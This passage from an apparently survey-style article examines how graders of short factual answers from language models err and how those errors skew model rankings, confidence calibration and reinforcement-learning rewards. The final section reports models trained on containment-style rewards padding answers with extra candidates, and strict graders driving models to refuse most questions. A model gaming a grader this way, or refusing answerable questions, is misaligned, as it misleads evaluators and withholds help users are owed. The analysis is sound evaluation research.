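SAFE (2024) discourages short responses by setting a target number of supported claims, K. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and the final score combines recall with precision as token F1 does. VeriScore (2024) keeps this idea but extracts only verifiable claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a list of facts weighted by importance.

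A target number of claims suits biographies but not questions with one short answer. With K = 20, the value Amatya and colleagues use for biographies, A would score 0.10, B 0.26, C 0.17 and D 0.09. The plain correct name would rank below the response with a false addition and barely above the one with two names. For short factual questions, the reference is a better check on completeness than any such target.

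### What splitting gets wrong

A claim can change meaning when a program extracts it from its sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If the program extracts only "France has a population of 64.5 million", the verifier may find a total that includes those departments and reject a correct statement. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) also cites work showing that very fine splitting can remove context and add noise.

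Keeping everything in one claim causes the opposite problem, because one wrong detail fails the whole claim. If the year is wrong, the correct population gets no credit. Liu and colleagues therefore store a core statement and attach details such as time and place to it as separate units. The French example has three units, the population, the year and the exclusion, so an answer with the wrong year loses one third of the credit.

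They tested the method on 157 biographies that people had already checked claim by claim. When run with each of five language models, the method gave scores that differed from the human scores by an average of 0.079 to 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.087 to 0.090 for VeriScore. The improvement is consistent but small, and both methods' scores correlated similarly with the human scores.

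Rival answers are harder to split into claims than facts with details attached. "Van Dijk or Weghorst" doesn't assert that either man scored, so a splitter that writes one claim for each changes the meaning. The resulting score of 0.5 would also hide the lack of a single answer. A judge can be instructed to check directly whether the response commits to one answer.

#### How often the split is wrong

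Manual checks suggest that modern splitters make few serious mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people read 410 claims from 15 responses. One claim misrepresented the response, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. For *VetScore*, researchers examined 120 segments and found problems in 11, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. They corrected all 11 by hand and reran the scoring. The scores of those segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

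Both checks are small, and they measure whether a list of claims is faithful, but a second run could still produce a different list. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. A difference of one or two claims has little effect on the score of a biography with 27 claims, but a large effect on the score of a response such as C, which has three. If one run merges "scored" and "scored twice", C has two claims and scores 0.50 instead of 0.67.

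#### Missing evidence and irrelevant truths

The larger errors seem to come from the evidence. VeriScore labels a claim "not supported" if its search results don't back it up, so false claims and obscure true ones get the same label. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against web search results and against each subject's Wikipedia article. Switching from search results to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote at length, and changed how the models ranked.

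Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A benchmark that used such a grader to penalise false added claims would also penalise many true ones, especially in responses that mention little-known facts.

Claim-based scores also reward true statements that have nothing to do with the request. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to identify irrelevant claims and gave those claims no credit, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general requests. These figures are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims the model flagged were actually irrelevant. The problem is likely to be worse for short questions, since almost everything beyond the direct answer is a side claim.

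### Grading with facts about the question

FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues propose, keeps the reference and adds outside facts, without splitting the response into claims. Using only the question, a language model writes up to three Wikipedia search queries. A program collects about 4,000 characters of passages, and the model condenses them into a note of at most six sentences or records that the passages are inconclusive.

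The search doesn't use the response, so a confident false answer can't steer it towards pages that seem to confirm that answer. The same note can also be used for every response to the question. But a note about the football question should name Weghorst, while there is no reason for it to mention the shoot-out, and without that fact it is no better than the reference for telling B from C.

#### Five fields and a score

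A judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the response, and fills in a form with five fields:

1. Commitment: does the response give one answer, several without choosing, or none?
2. Reference relation: is the answer equivalent to a reference, more specific, coarser, partial or different?
3. Note verdict: does the note support the answer, contradict it or leave it open?
4. Knowledge verdict: from what the judge learned in training, is the answer correct, incorrect or unsure?
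5. Material error: does the response contain a false statement about "the very thing the question asks"?

The judge skips fields that it doesn't need. If the answer matches a reference, for example, the note and the judge's own knowledge play no part in the form. A program converts the choices into a form score:

| Result | Form score |
|---|---|
| No substantive answer | 0 |
| Several candidates without a choice | 0.25 |
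| Equivalent to a reference, or more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
| No such match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No such match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Coarser than the references, note leaves it open | 0.85 |
| Partial, note leaves it open | 0.6 |
| Different, note leaves it open, judge considers it correct / is unsure / considers it incorrect | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |

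A material error multiplies the form score by 0.25. The judge also estimates h, the probability that a careful human fact-checker would accept the response, and the final score is 0.9 × form score + 0.1 × h.

One test question asks for the largest city in Ohio. The reference answer is Cleveland, but the response is Columbus, which has since overtaken Cleveland. The response is labelled "different" from the reference, the note supports it, and its final score is 1.00. A judge that saw only the references gave the same response 0.

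#### The four responses

The scores below follow from the rules, with assumed values for h.

| Response | Commitment | Reference relation | Material error | Form score | h | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the name alone | One answer | Equivalent | None | 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| B: true additions | One answer | Equivalent | None | 1 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| C: one false addition | One answer | Equivalent | None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.950 |
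| D: two names | Several | Not needed | Not needed | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.230 |

C has no material error because the question doesn't ask who won, and the prompt tells the judge to ignore errors in details the question doesn't ask about. The false claim can lower the score only through h. Even if the judge were certain a fact-checker would reject C, the score would be 0.90. FactForm therefore treats C much as the SimpleQA Verified prompt does.

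D gets a low score under either reading. If the judge takes "and" to mean that both men scored, it may treat D as one answer that includes the reference and a wrong name. The wrong name counts as a material error, so the form score is 1 × 0.25, the same as if the judge had treated D as several candidates.

It is less clear whether the error concerns "the very thing asked" in a response such as "Wout Weghorst, who scored in the first half". The addition is false because both of his goals came late in the match. The prompt lists a wrong year for the event in question as a material error, which suggests that a wrong time for the goal might also count, but the question asks only who scored. The final score is at most 0.325 if the judge finds a material error and at least 0.90 if it does not.

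### The answers used to test it

Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on answers from EVOUNA, a dataset built for comparing graders (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*). It has answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. One system, FiD, looks up passages and returns short phrases. The others are GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, mostly as they were in April 2023.

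The researchers labelled each answer themselves by comparing it with the references. Under their guidelines, annotators judge only the direct answer and ignore any explanation after it, so C would count as correct. They also kept references with factual errors if the format was sound. For example, the reference answer to whether Star Wars was a book or a film first is "film", which Wang and colleagues themselves list as wrong.

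EVOUNA also shows that GPT-3.5, an early LLM judge, had trouble with long answers. It rejected about 6% of FiD's correct answers to the Natural Questions set, but 35% of Bing Chat's, which contained much more surrounding text. Telling it to ignore background information lowered its accuracy on Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 65.7%. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy to 80.4%, still a little below simple containment's 82.3%. Newer judges are much better, but an instruction to ignore extra content may not work as intended.

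### Nine graders compared

Feng and colleagues sampled 998 answers, each to a different question, with about equal numbers from each system and from each of EVOUNA's two labels. They excluded questions they had used to develop FactForm and locked all the graders' scores before anyone relabelled the answers.

Two annotators then judged 400 of the answers, looking up the facts themselves without seeing the references or the scores. The 400 included every answer on which FactForm clearly disagreed with one of the three LLM judges, plus a random sample of the rest, with weights to correct for the uneven selection. A third annotator settled 44 disagreements. Of the 400 answers, 272 counted as correct, 112 as incorrect and 16 as neither, mostly because they didn't answer the question.

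The table gives each grader's errors on the 384 answers with a verdict. The three LLM judges saw the references but no other facts.

| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
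| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

Exact match and token F1 gave correct answers less than half the credit they deserved, as expected when four of the five systems write sentences. BEM and PEDANTS gave wrong answers average scores of 0.395 and 0.318 respectively, which is consistent with earlier evidence that BEM accepts invented details. Containment accepted few wrong answers, probably because systems asked a simple question seldom list many candidates or mention the right name only to reject it. A model trained to exploit containment could behave very differently.

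FactForm rejects fewer correct answers, but its lenient error is about the same as the five-point judge's and higher than the two-verdict judge's. Someone who mainly wants to avoid crediting wrong answers would still choose the two-verdict judge.

The LLM judges may be strict partly because of their prompts. For instance, the judge that gave a score from 0 to 1 was told not to let unsupported extra statements be "silently ignored", but it had only the references to check them against. A true addition, such as the shoot-out result in B, could then lose credit because the reference is short.

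#### Where the references were wrong

By the weighted estimate, about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect were factually correct. Some were marked incorrect because the reference was outdated, as in the Ohio question, and others because the reference list was incomplete. FactForm's whole advantage comes from the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, where its balanced error was 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the LLM judges. Among answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the judge with two verdicts had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 compared with 0.244). A benchmark with complete and current references may therefore gain nothing from FactForm.

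Only about 4% of the answers that EVOUNA marks correct were factually incorrect. EVOUNA's annotators disregarded explanations, while the new annotators rejected any answer with a material factual error. The 4% should therefore include answers like C whose false addition the new annotators considered material, and answers that matched a wrong reference. Such cases were apparently uncommon for these systems on these questions. The figure excludes false additions that the new annotators considered immaterial.

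#### What the form and the note contribute

Feng and colleagues also reran FactForm without the note, and its balanced error rose from 0.077 to 0.087, still lower than that of the LLM judges. Giving those judges the note lowered their balanced errors to between 0.095 and 0.097. So the form and the facts each account for part of the improvement.

The penalty for material errors had little effect on the balanced error, which would have risen from 0.077 to 0.083 without it and fallen to 0.075 with a full penalty. Too few verdicts depended on the penalty for this test to settle how heavily to penalise a false addition.

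The rule for several candidates looks too harsh on this sample. The annotators judged 69% of the answers with that label correct, perhaps because some questions have more than one right answer. Only about 2% of all answers received the label, but their fixed score of 0.25 caused 13% of FactForm's balanced error. D deserves a low score because van Dijk didn't score in open play, but a response that gives two true answers doesn't deserve one.

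### Limits of the test

The test covers short factual questions in English, and FactForm takes its facts only from Wikipedia. For 212 of the 998 questions, the passages it found didn't settle the answer, so the judge worked without a note. A poorly worded note can also mislead the judge. For a question about which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale, the reference is 8, but the note described gales as covering forces 8 and 9, and FactForm accepted the wrong answer "9".

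The answers are from 2023, and current models may add more or different content. The main results use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra instead, FactForm no longer led on balanced error. It had a balanced error of 0.071 on the 285 answers that it and the three LLM judges all scored, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for those judges. The difference could be due to chance, and these were the less disputed answers.

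Side claims still mostly go unpenalised. The annotators accepted an answer if it had no "material factual error", and FactForm's form uses almost the same criterion. The comparison shows that FactForm applies this criterion fairly well, but it can't show that the criterion is right for readers who rely on the whole response.

Getting better evidence on side claims would require a search for each one, which is most of the work of claim-by-claim checking. FactForm already costs about $0.0034 per answer for two runs, four times as much as one of the reference-based judges. One compromise might be to grade the direct answer against the reference and the note, and check individual claims only in responses that add something. Responses B and C would then each need a search for the result of the shoot-out, and A and D would need no second check.

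### Scoring overreach itself

Some rubrics measure unsupported content directly and leave correctness aside. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* applies one to 14,922 explanations that three language models wrote about unusual days in students' sleep, activity or mood data. It covers five ways in which an explanation can exceed the evidence:

- It names a cause that the data don't establish.
- It fails to acknowledge that data are missing.
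- It expresses too much confidence.
- It gets the timing or order of events wrong.
- It suggests a diagnosis.

The score is the share of rubric items on which the explanation claims more than the evidence supports. Models often described the unusual day correctly but then attributed it to causes such as stress or fatigue without enough support. Giving them more data didn't reliably reduce these unsupported attributions. Instructions to stay within the evidence reduced but didn't eliminate them.

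This rubric penalises claims that lack support, even if they are true. A student may have slept badly because of stress, but the data given to the model didn't show that. This standard makes sense when the model has to explain a fixed set of data. When answering benchmark questions, though, a model can usually use anything it learned in training, so B isn't wrong to mention the shoot-out.

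## What grading errors do to rankings, confidence and training

The harm a grader's errors do depends on which models and answers they affect, not only on their average size. If a grader withholds the same share of credit from every model, all the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. Errors do more damage when they mainly affect one model or one style of answer. In training, they can also change how a model writes.

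### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The terse model adds extra content to 10 of its correct answers, and the verbose model adds it to 50. A strict grader rejects every wrong answer and one in five of the correct answers with extra content, but accepts every other correct answer.

| Model | Correct answers | With extra content | Wrongly rejected | Score |
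|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 70 | 10 | 2 | 68 |
| Talkative | 70 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The terse model leads by eight points because of its style. Even if the talkative model gave five more correct answers with no extra content, it would score 65 and still come second.

Across both models, the grader's strict error is 12/140, or about 0.09. If another grader wrongly rejected six correct answers from each model, its strict error would be the same, but both models would score 64.

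For a model with true accuracy a, strict error s and lenient error l, the measured score is

score = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)l = l + a(1 − s − l)

If s and l are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the ranking is right, but the gaps between models are multiplied by 1 − s − l. With the error rates that Feng and colleagues measured for their two-verdict judge, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.8 points. With the rates for exact match, it would appear as 1.7 points, which random variation could easily hide.

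In the example, s is 0.03 for the terse model and 0.14 for the talkative one, so the formula no longer guarantees a correct ranking. Kamalloo and colleagues found a much larger distortion, with exact match scoring zero-shot InstructGPT 40 points below a system that human judges rated equally accurate. Lenient errors can also distort a ranking, for instance when containment favours a model that lists several candidate answers. Anyone comparing models should therefore have people grade a sample from each one and report both error rates for each model.

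### Choosing a confidence rule

Uneven errors can also mislead a developer working with only one model. After the model answers, the developer can use a second prompt to get a probability that the answer is correct. This raw confidence is often too high or too low, so developers fit a correction to answers that a grader has labelled. The correction can be a Platt map, which is an S-shaped curve, or an isotonic map, which is a series of steps that never go down as raw confidence rises. The simplest option is a constant, which gives every answer the same probability. The finished system shows only answers whose corrected confidence reaches a threshold.

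Developers can choose between these rules using the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

Feng and colleagues derive how grading errors change the comparison. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that two rules give answer i, Yᵢ the human label and sᵢ the grader's label. Let Δ be the first rule's Brier score minus the second's, so a negative Δ favours the first rule. Then, for n equally weighted answers,

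Δ(grader) − Δ(human) = −(2/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ)

This follows from expanding the squares. For a single answer, (a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2y(a − b), and only the last term depends on the label y.

In one case from the paper, the isotonic map gives a correct answer a probability of 0.72, raw confidence gives it 1.00, and exact match marks it wrong. The gap between the rules is −0.28 and the grading error is −1, so the term before division by n is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56. Comparing squared errors directly gives the same figure. The isotonic map's squared error is higher than that of raw confidence by 0.28² − 0² ≈ 0.08 with the human label, but lower by 1² − 0.72² ≈ 0.48 with the exact-match label, so the grading error moves the comparison by 0.56 towards the less confident rule.

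#### A reversed choice

In their pilot test, Feng and colleagues had two language models answer questions from three datasets. They used exact-match labels to fit the maps and choose a rule for each combination of model and dataset. They fixed these choices before anyone labelled the 180 test answers. Human annotators judged 141 of those answers correct or incorrect, and nearly all the others were refusals. A second test used new questions and one rule for all combinations.

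The table shows the Brier score of the chosen rules minus that of raw confidence, so negative figures favour the chosen rules.

| Test | Answers | Exact-match labels | Human labels | 95% interval, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 141 | −0.239 | +0.103 | 0.033 to 0.166 |
| New questions | 144 | −0.121 | +0.017 | −0.031 to 0.060 |

In the pilot, the chosen rules scored much better than raw confidence under exact match but worse under human labels. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every grading error favoured whichever rule was less confident in that answer. The total shift was 0.342, so by the identity, the chosen rules must have given those 48 answers probabilities 0.50 lower on average than raw confidence did.

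At a threshold of 0.8, a system using the chosen rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than a system using raw confidence, but only 8 more wrong ones.

The evidence for a reversal is limited. On the new questions, the difference under human labels was small, and its interval included zero unless refusals counted as failures. Extra content can't explain much of the pilot result, because the prompt asked for a concise answer without explanation. The errors came from paraphrases, incomplete reference lists and partly wrong references.

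A later check used the 998 EVOUNA answers, most of which come from chat or instruction-following models that write more freely. Grading with exact match or token F1 led to choosing the constant, whose Brier score under human labels was 0.042 worse than the best rule's. The other graders, including FactForm, led to choosing a rule within 0.002 of the best. A separate model supplied the confidence figures, so the check doesn't show how well the original systems' own confidence predicts whether their answers are correct.

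#### The same errors on different answers

Feng and colleagues also tested whether it matters which answers the errors fall on when the size of the errors stays the same. On Qwen's answers to TriviaQA questions, an LLM judge with a five-point scale led to the wrong rule in every run. They then shuffled the judge's errors among answers with the same dataset, model and human label. This left the average error unchanged but led to the wrong rule in only 8.2% of the shuffles.

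Running a judge several times and averaging the scores reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

### Graders as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A strict grader keeps lowering the benchmark score of a model that adds extra text, but a model in training can learn to leave that text out.

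The table shows the incentives each scoring rule creates for a model with two equally likely candidate answers. The two answers have the same number of words and share none. The last column uses response B, which names Weghorst and adds true details.

| Reward | One guess, on average | Both candidates | No answer | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
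| Containment | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge that rejects lists without a choice | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These figures are calculations, and training may not produce every behaviour the rewards favour in a real model. Response C, with the false shoot-out result, gets the same reward as B under the first three schemes, so none of those three discourages false side claims. All four also reward a guess more than no answer.

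#### Answer length and accuracy

*Search-R1* (2025), a widely copied method for training models to search, uses exact match to grade only the final answer, which a program extracts from the response. This removes most of the penalty for long responses.

*R1-Searcher* (2025) compares three rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives average results on three datasets. An answer that passes containment but fails exact match contains the reference plus other words, so the last column roughly measures extra text.

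| Reward in training | Containment score | Exact match score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 39.7 | 36.3 | 3.4 |
| Containment | 59.5 | 50.5 | 9.0 |
| Token F1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 7.6 |

Training with the containment reward produced the most answers with extra words, as expected from its incentive. *R1-Searcher* also reports that this reward often led to long responses with irrelevant information around the correct answer.

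The exact-match model had the lowest accuracy. It was only about three points behind on one dataset but roughly 25 to 35 points behind on the other two. On one of those two, it scored 29.0 under both exact match and containment, so most of its answers there were wrong, rather than correct answers with extra words that exact match missed.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that training with a reward it calls exact match led to very long answers, because these were more likely to contain the correct one. Strict exact match would score such answers zero, so the reward may have checked only whether the reference answer appeared somewhere in the response. The paper switched to token F1 to fix the problem.

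Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, got the opposite result on accuracy. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.422 by exact match after exact-match training and 0.391 after F1 training. Exact-match training even gave the higher F1, 0.496 compared with 0.471.

Early in training, answers were 18% longer with the F1 reward than with exact match, averaging 2.85 units rather than 2.42 (probably tokens, the word fragments that models process). Naming a second candidate would roughly double an answer's length, so even if second candidates caused the whole increase, only about one answer in six would have included one. The study doesn't count such answers, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to hedge in this way.

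The F1-trained model's main failure was that it stopped answering. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one. But exact match also gives zero for both, so this can't fully explain why F1 training was less stable. Deducting 0.1 when the model didn't search and 0.1 when it didn't answer solved the problem and raised the model's exact match score to 0.429.

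These results don't show that either reward is generally better. Jayadas and colleagues and *R1-Searcher* both found that F1 worked better, but the studies used different models and training methods. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a small penalty for not answering changed which reward performed best.

#### Judges as rewards

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, replaced token F1 with an LLM judge and found that their search agent became substantially more accurate. They used a cheap judge for training and a stronger one for testing. The two agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. The researchers attributed 15 of the 28 disagreements to errors by the cheap judge and 13 to errors by the stronger one. However, both judges were Gemini models, so they may share some errors, and an agent trained to satisfy one could gain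 undeserved credit from the other. In a sample of 100 judgments, the stronger judge's verdicts closely matched the researchers' own. The questions had short answers, so these results are little evidence of how well the judges handle side claims.

Some developers still train with one kind of grader and test with another. *SearchGym* (2026) uses token F1 as the reward and an LLM judge for evaluation. If the agent learns to raise its F1 by dropping useful explanations, the judge's score may not change.

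Exact-match training can produce good short answers without improving longer ones. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the *Search-R1* method. Its average accuracy on seven short-answer benchmarks, graded with the SimpleQA prompt, was 0.601, compared with 0.486 for an untrained model that searched by following a prompt. On long research reports, the published comparisons imply that the trained model scored about 6% lower than the untrained one. With a different, 4-billion-parameter model, the trained and untrained versions scored about the same on reports. The study doesn't isolate the cause, but exact-match training doesn't reward explanation.

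#### A judge that sees only the failures

Some developers combine string matching with a judge. In Zhang and colleagues' search tasks, the judge receives only answers that fail exact match. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a similar design that also checks numbers and sets of items by rule before calling a judge.

The judge in such a pipeline can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. The combined strict error is therefore no higher than that of either grader alone, and the combined lenient error is no lower. If an incorrect answer passes when either grader accepts it, the combined lenient error is at most the sum of the two graders' lenient errors. Feng and colleagues' figures for exact match (0.010) and a two-verdict judge (0.027) give a combined lenient error between 0.027 and 0.037. With containment (0.058) in place of exact match, it would be between 0.058 and 0.085.

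Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, so the larger risk is in the second step, with the judge. A model makes many attempts during training, and any wrong answer the judge accepts earns a reward. This risk is inferred, since neither paper compares its pipeline with one in which the judge checks every answer.

Correct answers with extra content always go to the judge, so if the judge is too strict with them, the model still has an incentive to be terse.

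#### Penalties for wrong answers

To discourage guessing, a developer can score a wrong answer lower than a refusal. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a two-way reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with a three-way reward, which gives refusals 0 instead. The table shows average results on four benchmarks for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that could read retrieved documents. All figures are percentages, and the refusal figures are calculated from the other two columns.

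| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Two-way reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The two-way reward almost eliminated refusals. Compared with it, the three-way reward lowered wrong answers by 29 points but also lowered correct answers by 8 points.

A strict grader can upset this balance. Suppose a model's answer is correct with probability p, and the grader has strict error s and accepts no wrong answers. The expected reward for answering is 2p(1 − s) − 1, so answering beats refusing only if

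p > 1 / (2(1 − s))

With a perfect grader, the model should answer when p is above 0.5. The two-verdict judge has a strict error s of 0.198, which raises that threshold to 0.62. Exact match had a strict error of 0.42 in the confidence experiment, which raises it to 0.86. If s is 0.5 or more, refusing is at least as good as giving an answer that is certain to be correct.

*TruthRL* reports a test of this kind, in which each model's score was its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. A model trained with a model-based grader scored 37.2, while one trained with a rule-based grader scored −3.6 and refused most questions. The formula probably explains this result, although a model can also lower s by learning to write answers in the form that the rules accept.

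*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how such a collapse can become permanent. If answering loses points on average, training can push a model towards refusing everything, and the signal that would reverse the change fades as answers become rare. With one common training method, the size of the penalty stops mattering once answers are rare enough, so reducing it then wouldn't help. The proposed fix is to make the model always answer and state its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence, and after training, developers set how confident the model must be for an answer to be shown.

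That would remove the incentive to refuse, but the confidence reports would still depend on the grader. A model trained with a score such as Brier learns to predict the label the grader gives it. If the grader rejects 42% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is certain it is right would learn to report a confidence of 0.58.
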